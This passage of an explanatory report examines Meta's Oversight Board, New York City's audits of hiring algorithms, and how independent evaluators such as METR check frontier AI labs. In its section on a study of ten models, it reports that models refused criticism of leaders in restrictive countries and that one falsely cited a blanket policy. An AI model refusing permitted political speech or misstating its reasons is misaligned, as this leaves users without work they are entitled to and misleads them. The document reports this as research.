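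No law makes the board's rulings binding. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a critique in a Harvard law journal, notes that they "technically bind no one". Meta has publicly committed to abide by them, according to its *Further asked questions*, and Yoshino says it has always done so. The hardest test of that commitment was a case about Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who had threatened opponents with violence in a long recorded speech. Meta had wanted to leave the video up but obeyed the board's order to remove it, although board members feared that Cambodia might ban Facebook in response.

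Yoshino nevertheless thinks the recommendations have mattered more than the rulings, many of which correct obvious mistakes. In one case, Meta's moderators had missed a coded message urging transgender people to kill themselves. The ruling removed a single post, but the board also questioned whether Meta trained its moderators to recognise such codes, which could affect many more posts.

### Appointment, removal and money

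Meta picked the board's first co-chairs and then chose the other original members with them. Since then the board has recruited its own members, and a trust separates it from the company. The table draws on the bylaws and on the charter of the Oversight Board (2023).

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What Meta still controls |
|---|---|---|
| The board votes on candidates and the trustees appoint them | Meta filling seats with allies | Meta selects the trustees and can suggest candidates |
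| Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in all, and those who have done their duties get renewed automatically | Meta quietly dropping critics | Future funding, which limits how many members the board can afford |
| The trustees can remove members only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a ruling | Punishment for unwelcome decisions | Changes to the code's rules on conflicts of interest need Meta's consent |
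| Money paid into the trust is irrevocable | Meta taking funds back after a ruling | Meta decides whether to pay in more |
| Meta must supply a basic case file | Decisions made without the facts | Meta can refuse further requests on legal, privacy and other grounds |
| Taking away one of the board's existing powers needs the votes of two-thirds of its members | Meta weakening the board on its own | Meta can veto changes to the charter |

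In a public consultation, outsiders objected to the company having the power to remove board members, so Facebook (2019) gave that power to the trust. The trustees include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School, who seem unlikely to take orders from the company on individual cases.

Funding is the weakest of these protections. Meta had spent over $200 million on the board by April 2025, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the budget significantly, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might pay nothing after that, and that staff expected layoffs.

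The following month Meta agreed to provide more funding. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that the money would secure the board's work through 2028. Reuters put the amount at $13 million, less than half of the $30 million or more a year that Meta had promised in 2024. An irrevocable trust prevents Meta from taking money back, but a company that dislikes its overseer can still let the money run out.

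### What the adoption rate counts

By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its recommendations in whole or in part. Meta reports that it had responded to 326 recommendations by 31 December 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). A response can be a refusal, so this figure doesn't show how many recommendations Meta accepted.

In March 2026 the board ruled on a fabricated video of an attack on Israel and made seven recommendations about deceptive AI content. Meta's reply of 8 May illustrates the categories. Khaled Mansour, another co-chair, reviews it in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

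| Meta's answer | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 1 | Create a separate set of rules for AI-generated content |
| Work Meta says it already does | 1 | Stop relying only on outside partners to flag dangerous misinformation in a crisis |
| Partly implemented | 3 | Improve the tools that detect and label AI content |
| Assessing feasibility | 2 | Explain the penalties for not disclosing altered content |

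Meta can also implement a recommendation in full, though it did not claim to have done so with any of these seven. Mansour says a few older recommendations have stayed in the "assessing feasibility" category for more than two years. The "already does" category is the hardest to interpret. Meta may have had the practice all along, or it may be describing something weaker than what the board asked for, as Mansour suspects here. Mansour and *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) both cite the 75% figure, but neither explains how the board counts such answers.

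The adoption rate would overstate the board's influence even if everyone agreed on the categories. Suppose the board makes 100 recommendations and Meta adopts 75, but Meta had already planned to do 60 of those. The board then changed Meta's plans on only 15 of the other 40, or 37.5%. If Meta had planned to do only 20, outsiders would see the same 75% adoption rate, but the board would have changed Meta's plans on 55 of the other 80, or about 69%.

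The rate can mislead in other ways too. A board that wants a good score can recommend changes that are easy to make. A partial adoption might include most of what the board wanted or very little. The rate also doesn't capture some effects, as when a recommendation keeps a planned project from being cut from the budget, or when Meta restores a post because the board has shown interest in it.

No independent study seems to have separated the changes the board caused from those Meta would have made anyway. The best available evidence comes from individual changes. The board recommended that Meta tell users when it removes a post because of a government request. Meta did so in 2024, and Turner credits the board's guidance. Over one year, the share of users notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Meta wrote that account, but a company has no obvious reason to credit a critic for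 its own idea.

Some of Meta's most senior managers told Klonick that they had opposed the board but later came to value it, and she thinks the policy staff like having the board do difficult thinking for them. This suggests that Meta uses the board's advice, but it may also mean that the advice rarely requires the company to give up much.

### The rules Meta changed in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people. It also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and relied on users to report them. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reports that critics then questioned the board's purpose.

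Meta could have requested a policy advisory opinion before any of this, but the charter leaves such requests to the company. No public record shows that it made one. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and had not said whether it had studied their effects on human rights.

The board made that complaint while deciding a group of cases under the new rules. It let Meta leave up some posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms, ordered it to remove others containing racist slurs, and made 17 recommendations, according to The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*. Meta welcomed the rulings that left posts up and did not comment on the removals, and the new rules stayed in force.

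The board had no part in Meta's decision to launch Community Notes, the user-written replacement for fact-checks. "Capture" would be the wrong word for this, because the board had publicly rebuked Meta even though it depended on Meta for money. The 75% figure does not reflect the board's absence, because the board can score only recommendations it had the chance to make. Later in 2025, Meta did consult the board about whether to extend Community Notes beyond the United States.

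### Whether the board speaks for users

Users do not elect the board's members, who numbered 20 in July 2026. Members come from seven world regions and are mostly experts in fields such as law, human rights and journalism. The board's purpose under its charter is to protect free expression. Under the bylaws, members must act "on behalf of and in the interest of the board", and their duties do not include speaking for users.

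It would also be hard to say which users they should speak for. The Kenyan teacher wants the photograph restored, while the family of the man in it may want it removed. The board has to judge between them, as a court would. It gives affected people a form of standing, since a user can start a case, submit a statement and read the reasons for the result. Of the bodies in the earlier sections, it most resembles an ombudsman that can give orders on single cases. Like an ombudsman, it usually acts after the harm has happened.

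A March 2026 article in Just Security proposes separate "user councils" alongside expert boards. That division makes sense because a panel that has to be impartial cannot also argue for one side.

### A study of ten AI models

Carozza announced in *What We're Working on Next* (2026) that the board would press for human rights safeguards in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In July the board published its first research on these models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

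The researchers tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. They chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place they picked four targets, such as the head of state or the government as a whole. They sent each model seven requests about each target, repeating each request five times, and got 13,524 usable answers.

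Two of the seven requests asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these when the target was in a permissive place and 34% when it was in a restrictive one, but the rates varied widely.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
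| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles, and none against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. It sometimes claimed to have a policy against targeting any political leader. The researchers were in Australia, where Thai and Chinese speech laws do not apply, so they worry that models may be extending those laws to people who aren't subject to them.

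The study can't show why this happens. Companies may have trained the models to refuse, or the models may have picked up the pattern from their data. Some refusals mentioned the danger to protesters, which is a much greater concern in Thailand than in Britain. The gap appeared only in requests for criticism. Models refused to give political opinions 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused nearly all requests involving violence. The study used only English prompts and tested the models through developers' interfaces instead of the chatbots most people use. Ten places is also a small sample for a general claim about restrictive laws.

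One of the report's tables seems to contain a mistake. It compares refusals about Taiwan with those about the other permissive places, but its figures for five models contradict the main results. The contradictions disappear if six of the ten rows are labeled with the wrong model. In that case, the 22-point jump for Taiwan listed under Google's Gemini 3 Flash would belong to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese company's model. The main finding still holds, but a reader could blame the wrong developer.

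Meta funds the board but had no role in the study, in which its own model did poorly. The board asked AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the board has no formal way to influence the companies whose models it tested.

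### The case for boards at AI companies

Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, a fellow member, argued in July that AI companies should set up their own independent bodies. They think legislation is necessary but too slow to respond to each new generation of technology. They want the bodies to have irrevocable funding and members from around the world who serve fixed terms, and to publish reasons for their decisions. Some decisions would bind the company and the rest would be advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. Yoshino and Lemos consider existing arrangements, including Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, too secretive.

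They also cite Suzanne Nossel, another member, who objects that nothing enforces the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and that it gives users no rights. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) draws on experience of Meta's board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reached the Sirens. A company similarly binds itself when it funds an overseer irrevocably, but Meta's experience suggests that the commitment has to cover future payments as well as past ones.

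On 1 October the board addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

The people making these proposals have a stake in them. The board has wanted to work with other companies for years, and new clients would bring money that Meta doesn't control. According to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, Engadget found in April that the board had taken steps towards this and that Meta had so far declined to allow it. One option Platformer described was a break with Meta, after which the trust would create a new body to serve other platforms. The board's interest is a reason to check its arguments against its own record, though it doesn't make them wrong.

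By July no other company had publicly shown interest. Yoshino had approached several and found that they saw the board as too closely tied to Meta, worried about confidentiality and could already read its opinions for free. He now thinks each AI company would need its own board, unless several agreed to pay for a shared one from the start. He doesn't expect either to happen before a crisis. Similarly, social media companies that had considered a board told Klonick that their reputations weren't bad enough to need one.

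### From posts to releases

Some of the board's design would transfer easily to AI. A chatbot company also suspends accounts and refuses requests, and a user could appeal either decision. Meta's board took up its first case about disabled accounts in the second half of 2025, so it will soon have relevant experience. A duty to answer recommendations within 60 days would also suit an AI company.

A release is harder for a board to judge than a post. Suppose a company plans to let its chatbot remember everything a user has ever told it. Before the launch, no user has a complaint and there is no decision to appeal. The company could ask its board for an advisory opinion, but it could also announce the change first, as Meta did with its own changes in January 2025. OpenAI's adult mode would have raised the same problem for a board that waits for appeals, because nobody had used the feature. A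 board for releases would need the right to see certain plans before launch, which Meta's board does not have.

Its timetable would also have to be shorter. Six months is a long wait for a teacher whose post was deleted, but Meta can still restore the post. An AI company may have replaced the model by then, or published it for anyone to download, in which case it can't be recalled. The 30-day expedited procedure is a better starting point, though so far the board has used it to judge one item at a time.

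A board that reviewed chatbot conversations would also work from different evidence. Meta's board mostly reads posts that other people have already seen, and its bylaws exclude private messages, which are the closest thing on Meta's services to a conversation with a chatbot. To review chatbot conversations, a board would first need users' consent or have to remove identifying details.

Yoshino and Lemos want an AI board to apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, and they favour human rights law. Human rights law includes decades of reasoning about when a government may restrict speech, which helps with cases such as flyers about the king of Thailand. It has much less guidance on when a company should hold back a model because of how much it could help a novice with biology. To decide that, a board would need scientists and probably a safety threshold that the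 company had published before it knew how the model would score.

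## New York City's hiring algorithm audits

New York City was the first government to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on such software must have an independent auditor compare how often the software selects people of each sex and race, and must publish the results. The employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays the auditor. Job applicants have no say in the choice and cannot bring cases to the auditor, unlike Facebook users, who can bring cases to Meta's Oversight Board. Few employers have published an audit, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

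### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. The law applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interpreted that phrase narrowly in its final rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

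An employer might decide whom to interview by combining a software score with a recruiter's rating of each résumé. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 51% of the decision, but not if the score and the rating count equally. The same software could be sorting the same applicants in both cases, and only the employer knows the weights.

The rules also define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so the law does not cover software that searches for possible recruits before they apply.

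### What the audit measures

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool selects, then divides it by the rate of the group selected most often to get the impact ratio. If the tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the rates are 30% and 50%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

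Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. In a hypothetical example in the city's own rules, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would let the employer publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The ratio can also change a lot when groups are small. If one more of the Asian women had scored above the median, it would have been 0.44.

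For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, even if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20. The researchers work for Holistic AI, which sells bias audits, so they were criticising a measure that their own industry has to use.

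Rejected applicants can learn from a low ratio that the tool passes over people like them more often than others, but not why. The tool may penalise something irrelevant, or the groups may differ in a qualification that the job requires. Amsterdam's tests of its welfare algorithm compared how often the model was wrong about each group, but an impact ratio doesn't measure whether any selection was right, so even a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00.

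The audit doesn't have to cover disability or age. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the scores predict job performance, or ask whether an employer should be scoring people for "culture fit" at all. Applicants may care most about these questions.

### What applicants can find out

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. It also includes the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must keep the summary posted for at least six months after last using the tool.

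Applicants who live in the city must also get at least ten business days' notice that the employer will use such a tool, and of the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general statement on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", but the city's rules for this law state that an employer doesn't have to provide an alternative.

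An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### Who chooses the auditor

The rules bar anyone who has helped to build, distribute or use the tool from auditing it. They also bar anyone who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose the auditor, pay the fee and hire a different firm the next year. In one of the city's examples, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, the vendor gives the auditor data from several employers, and none of them has to ask the applicants anything.

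The auditor also has a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't settle whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or how to interpret the evidence. An auditor who hopes for repeat business has reason to make these choices in the client's favour.

Even an honest auditor can produce a misleading figure, because the rules let employers rely on data pooled with other employers' data. Take the employer whose tool selected 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.60. Suppose the vendor's other customers used the same tool on 900 women and 900 men, and it selected 450 of each. The pooled totals would be 480 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.96. The employer could publish 0.96 instead of 0.60, as long as it gave the auditor its own data.

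Auditors have some protection from conflicts of interest but very little independence, because the client appoints them, pays them and controls much of their information.

### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large test of how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker would. After an hour's training, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list of mostly firms that had hired Cornell graduates, plus some large internship providers. The researchers checked what the students found and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

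The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the rates may differ for warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

The study explains why nobody can know whether about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. It uses the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit or notice and cannot tell whether the law required one. The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice, which have different legal consequences.

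| Why a searcher might find nothing | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use a covered tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It is using a covered tool while it looks for an auditor | Yes |
| It has an audit but has decided not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
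| It sends its notices by email or post | No, though it must still publish the audit |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rules require clear and conspicuous posting |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City. The law may have protected the city's applicants from a biased tool even without published audit results, or it may have denied them a tool fairer than the recruiters it would have replaced. Applicants cannot find out which happened because no audit exists that could show it.

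More audits have appeared since. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit that employers and vendors had made public. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, still few for a city of New York's size.

### Why the published audits look so good

The reports in the Cornell search contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.80. But in interviews with Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

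Withholding a bad result can make financial sense. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the employer's own audit could cost far more. The researchers know of one employer that took down an audit with impact ratios below 0.80 for two groups. The employer didn't answer their questions, and may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in the city. Auditors also left out a fifth of the possible ratios, because the rules allow them to skip any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

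Auditors may also skew their results to please clients. There is no direct evidence of this in New York, but there is evidence from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the real figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative. Some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment alone contributed. New York's law is closer to the original arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

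### What the state found when it checked the city

The department that enforced the law relied mainly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law from the previous administration, and had received few complaints. She said it would continue with an "education-first approach".

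In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had tested the complaint system by phoning 311, the city's helpline, about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Even with a working helpline, applicants who never learn that software rejected them would not know to complain.

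The city department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. According to the Comptroller, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

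Nobody has fully investigated these 17 potential violations. But the sample probably made employers look more compliant than they are, because all 32 companies had published something. The department took their names from work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its check could not catch an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt explain that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's 17 findings. These refusals matter more than the promises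 because the department still depends on complaints, and most of the people who could complain don't know they have grounds to.

### Enforcement in 2026

The law's main duties are still the yearly audit, the public summary and the notice, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published in August. City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees.

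Enforcement may become tougher. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, now heads the department. In a speech around the start of October, he stressed enforcing existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. There seems to be no public record of a penalty under Local Law 144 since the Comptroller's report.

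Connecticut used New York's law as a model but left out the audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants what a hiring tool is for, what data it analyses and where the data come from. An earlier version of the bill would also have required them to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, which would probably have been more useful to a rejected applicant than an audit's table of ratios.

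### Audits that the company did not order

Journalists, academics and campaign groups can test a system without the deployer's permission. The best-documented case of such an audit changing a product is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe to test software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

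Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The last two rows make it more likely that the first audit caused the improvement, because Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, were still doing badly. They don't prove it, since nobody had measured those two companies' earlier versions, and the three companies the audit did name might already have been working on the problem. Still, this is stronger evidence of influence than anything yet published about an audit under Local Law 144.

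The companies repaired their software, but the audit did not address whether anyone should use it on people such as job applicants or suspects. Public pressure can force a decision about whether to use a system. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* cites British students whose protests made the government withdraw an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, which universities use to decide admissions.

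### Access and freedom

An outside auditor can choose the question, publish embarrassing results and repeat the audit the next year, but can examine only what the deployer leaves accessible. Buolamwini and Gebru could test facial analysis because the companies sold access to it. The Cornell students could not test hiring software this way, and after searching 391 employers they still didn't know how many used a tool covered by the law. A hired auditor can get the applicant data, but the client can keep the results from the public. Outside evaluators of frontier AI models face a similar choice between independence and access.

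The EU's Digital Services Act tries to give outsiders some of the access that insiders have. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo yearly audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) compares this duty with New York's. The platforms pay for these audits, much as employers or vendors do in New York. Under Article 40, researchers can separately apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. If it approves the application, it can require the platform to hand over the data.

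The company doesn't choose these researchers, and they must commit to making their results public free of charge. But they can use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to fundamental rights, and how platforms reduce them. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The article covers LinkedIn, which the EU has designated as a very large platform, but not the software an ordinary employer uses to rank applicants.

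A city could assign the auditors of hiring tools itself, pay them from a fee on employers or vendors, and have them send every result to a public register. Employers could then no longer hide an unfavorable audit or replace the auditor who wrote it. Applicants still wouldn't have a representative unless someone also asked them what the auditors should examine.

### The city's own use of AI

New York does suggest asking affected people about the AI that its own agencies use. The Office of Technology and Innovation's *AI Public Participation & Engagement Guidance* (effective 15 December 2025) advises agencies to consider involving the public when they define a problem, buy or build a tool, and monitor it. It suggests interviews, focus groups and resident panels, and recommends that agencies tell participants how their views will be used and report back to them. It also notes that some people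 may need childcare, transport or payment to take part.

The guidance doesn't apply to private employers, so it doesn't help someone rejected by a bank's hiring software. For city agencies it is only "preliminary" advice, with no penalty for ignoring it. If an agency does consult residents, the guidance doesn't require it to follow their views or explain why it rejected them. City & State (2026) reported that the State Comptroller raised a similar concern about the city's wider AI policies in August 2026, because some risk assessments were voluntary and the city relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used.

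## Who checks frontier AI releases now

Frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly choose their own checkers, much as New York employers choose who audits their hiring software. The labs became much more open in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work on their premises and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors. But these evaluators have no power to delay a release, and affected people have no say in who does the checking.

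| Body | Who chooses its members | Whom it answers to | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | The trust's purpose, which Anthropic and some large shareholders can enforce | Only indirectly, through the directors it appoints |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | That board | Yes |
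| METR's team at Anthropic | METR, which Anthropic invited | METR | No |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | The four organisations, which OpenAI selected | Those organisations, within terms agreed with OpenAI | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | The company that hires them | No such power announced |
| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

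### Trustees and directors

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a group of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a growing number of Anthropic's directors. Under the original schedule, the trust would elect a majority of the board by 2027. It appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

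The trustees don't vote on releases. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, left those decisions to the chief executive and another senior officer. Before releasing a model that needed a full risk assessment, the two had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust. The trustees could replace directors afterwards, but that is a slow and drastic way to object to one model.

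Anthropic's 2023 announcement summarised the trust's terms, but the company had not published the agreement itself when Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, examined the trust in 2024. The announcement did not give the trustees' pay or the size of the shareholder majority that can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Without knowing the size of that majority, outsiders cannot judge how easily investors who wanted faster releases could weaken the trust.

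OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns, and a 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general confirmed that it could halt one. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, but not on the board of the commercial company. The public cannot tell whether the committee has ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential and Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press when it asked in November 2025.

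### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has six people working at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave them equipment and office space. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), this "employee-like access" should narrow the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and that of outsiders.

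METR is fairly free to publish what it finds. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic as saying it gives up any veto over what METR publishes. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR can comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

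METR's most detailed report so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows why those categories matter. The evaluators studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

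Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, a much broader right than the one it described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers now see METR's conclusions with few of the reasons for them. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's first report under the narrower terms will be a better test of the new arrangement.

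METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the text. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

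The May review is decent evidence that METR influenced what Anthropic wrote about risk, but no evidence that it influenced a release, because Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the review covered, had been on sale since February. METR also designed its wider *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to be repeated periodically rather than before each release, so a company could launch a model between assessments.

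### How independent METR is

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, though it used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Its independence is still open to question. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

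METR's public disagreements with Anthropic count against the idea that Anthropic has captured it, but they did Anthropic little harm because METR accepted that the risks were low. Gyges makes the stronger point that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But those examiners work for a regulator that can give the bank orders, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

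Accenture, Anthropic's other main embedded evaluator, has much closer financial ties to the company. Anthropic pays the consulting firm to test its models and safeguards, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A month after announcing the partnership, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The experiment with centrally funded factory auditors in Gujarat also suggests this.

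### OpenAI's four assessors

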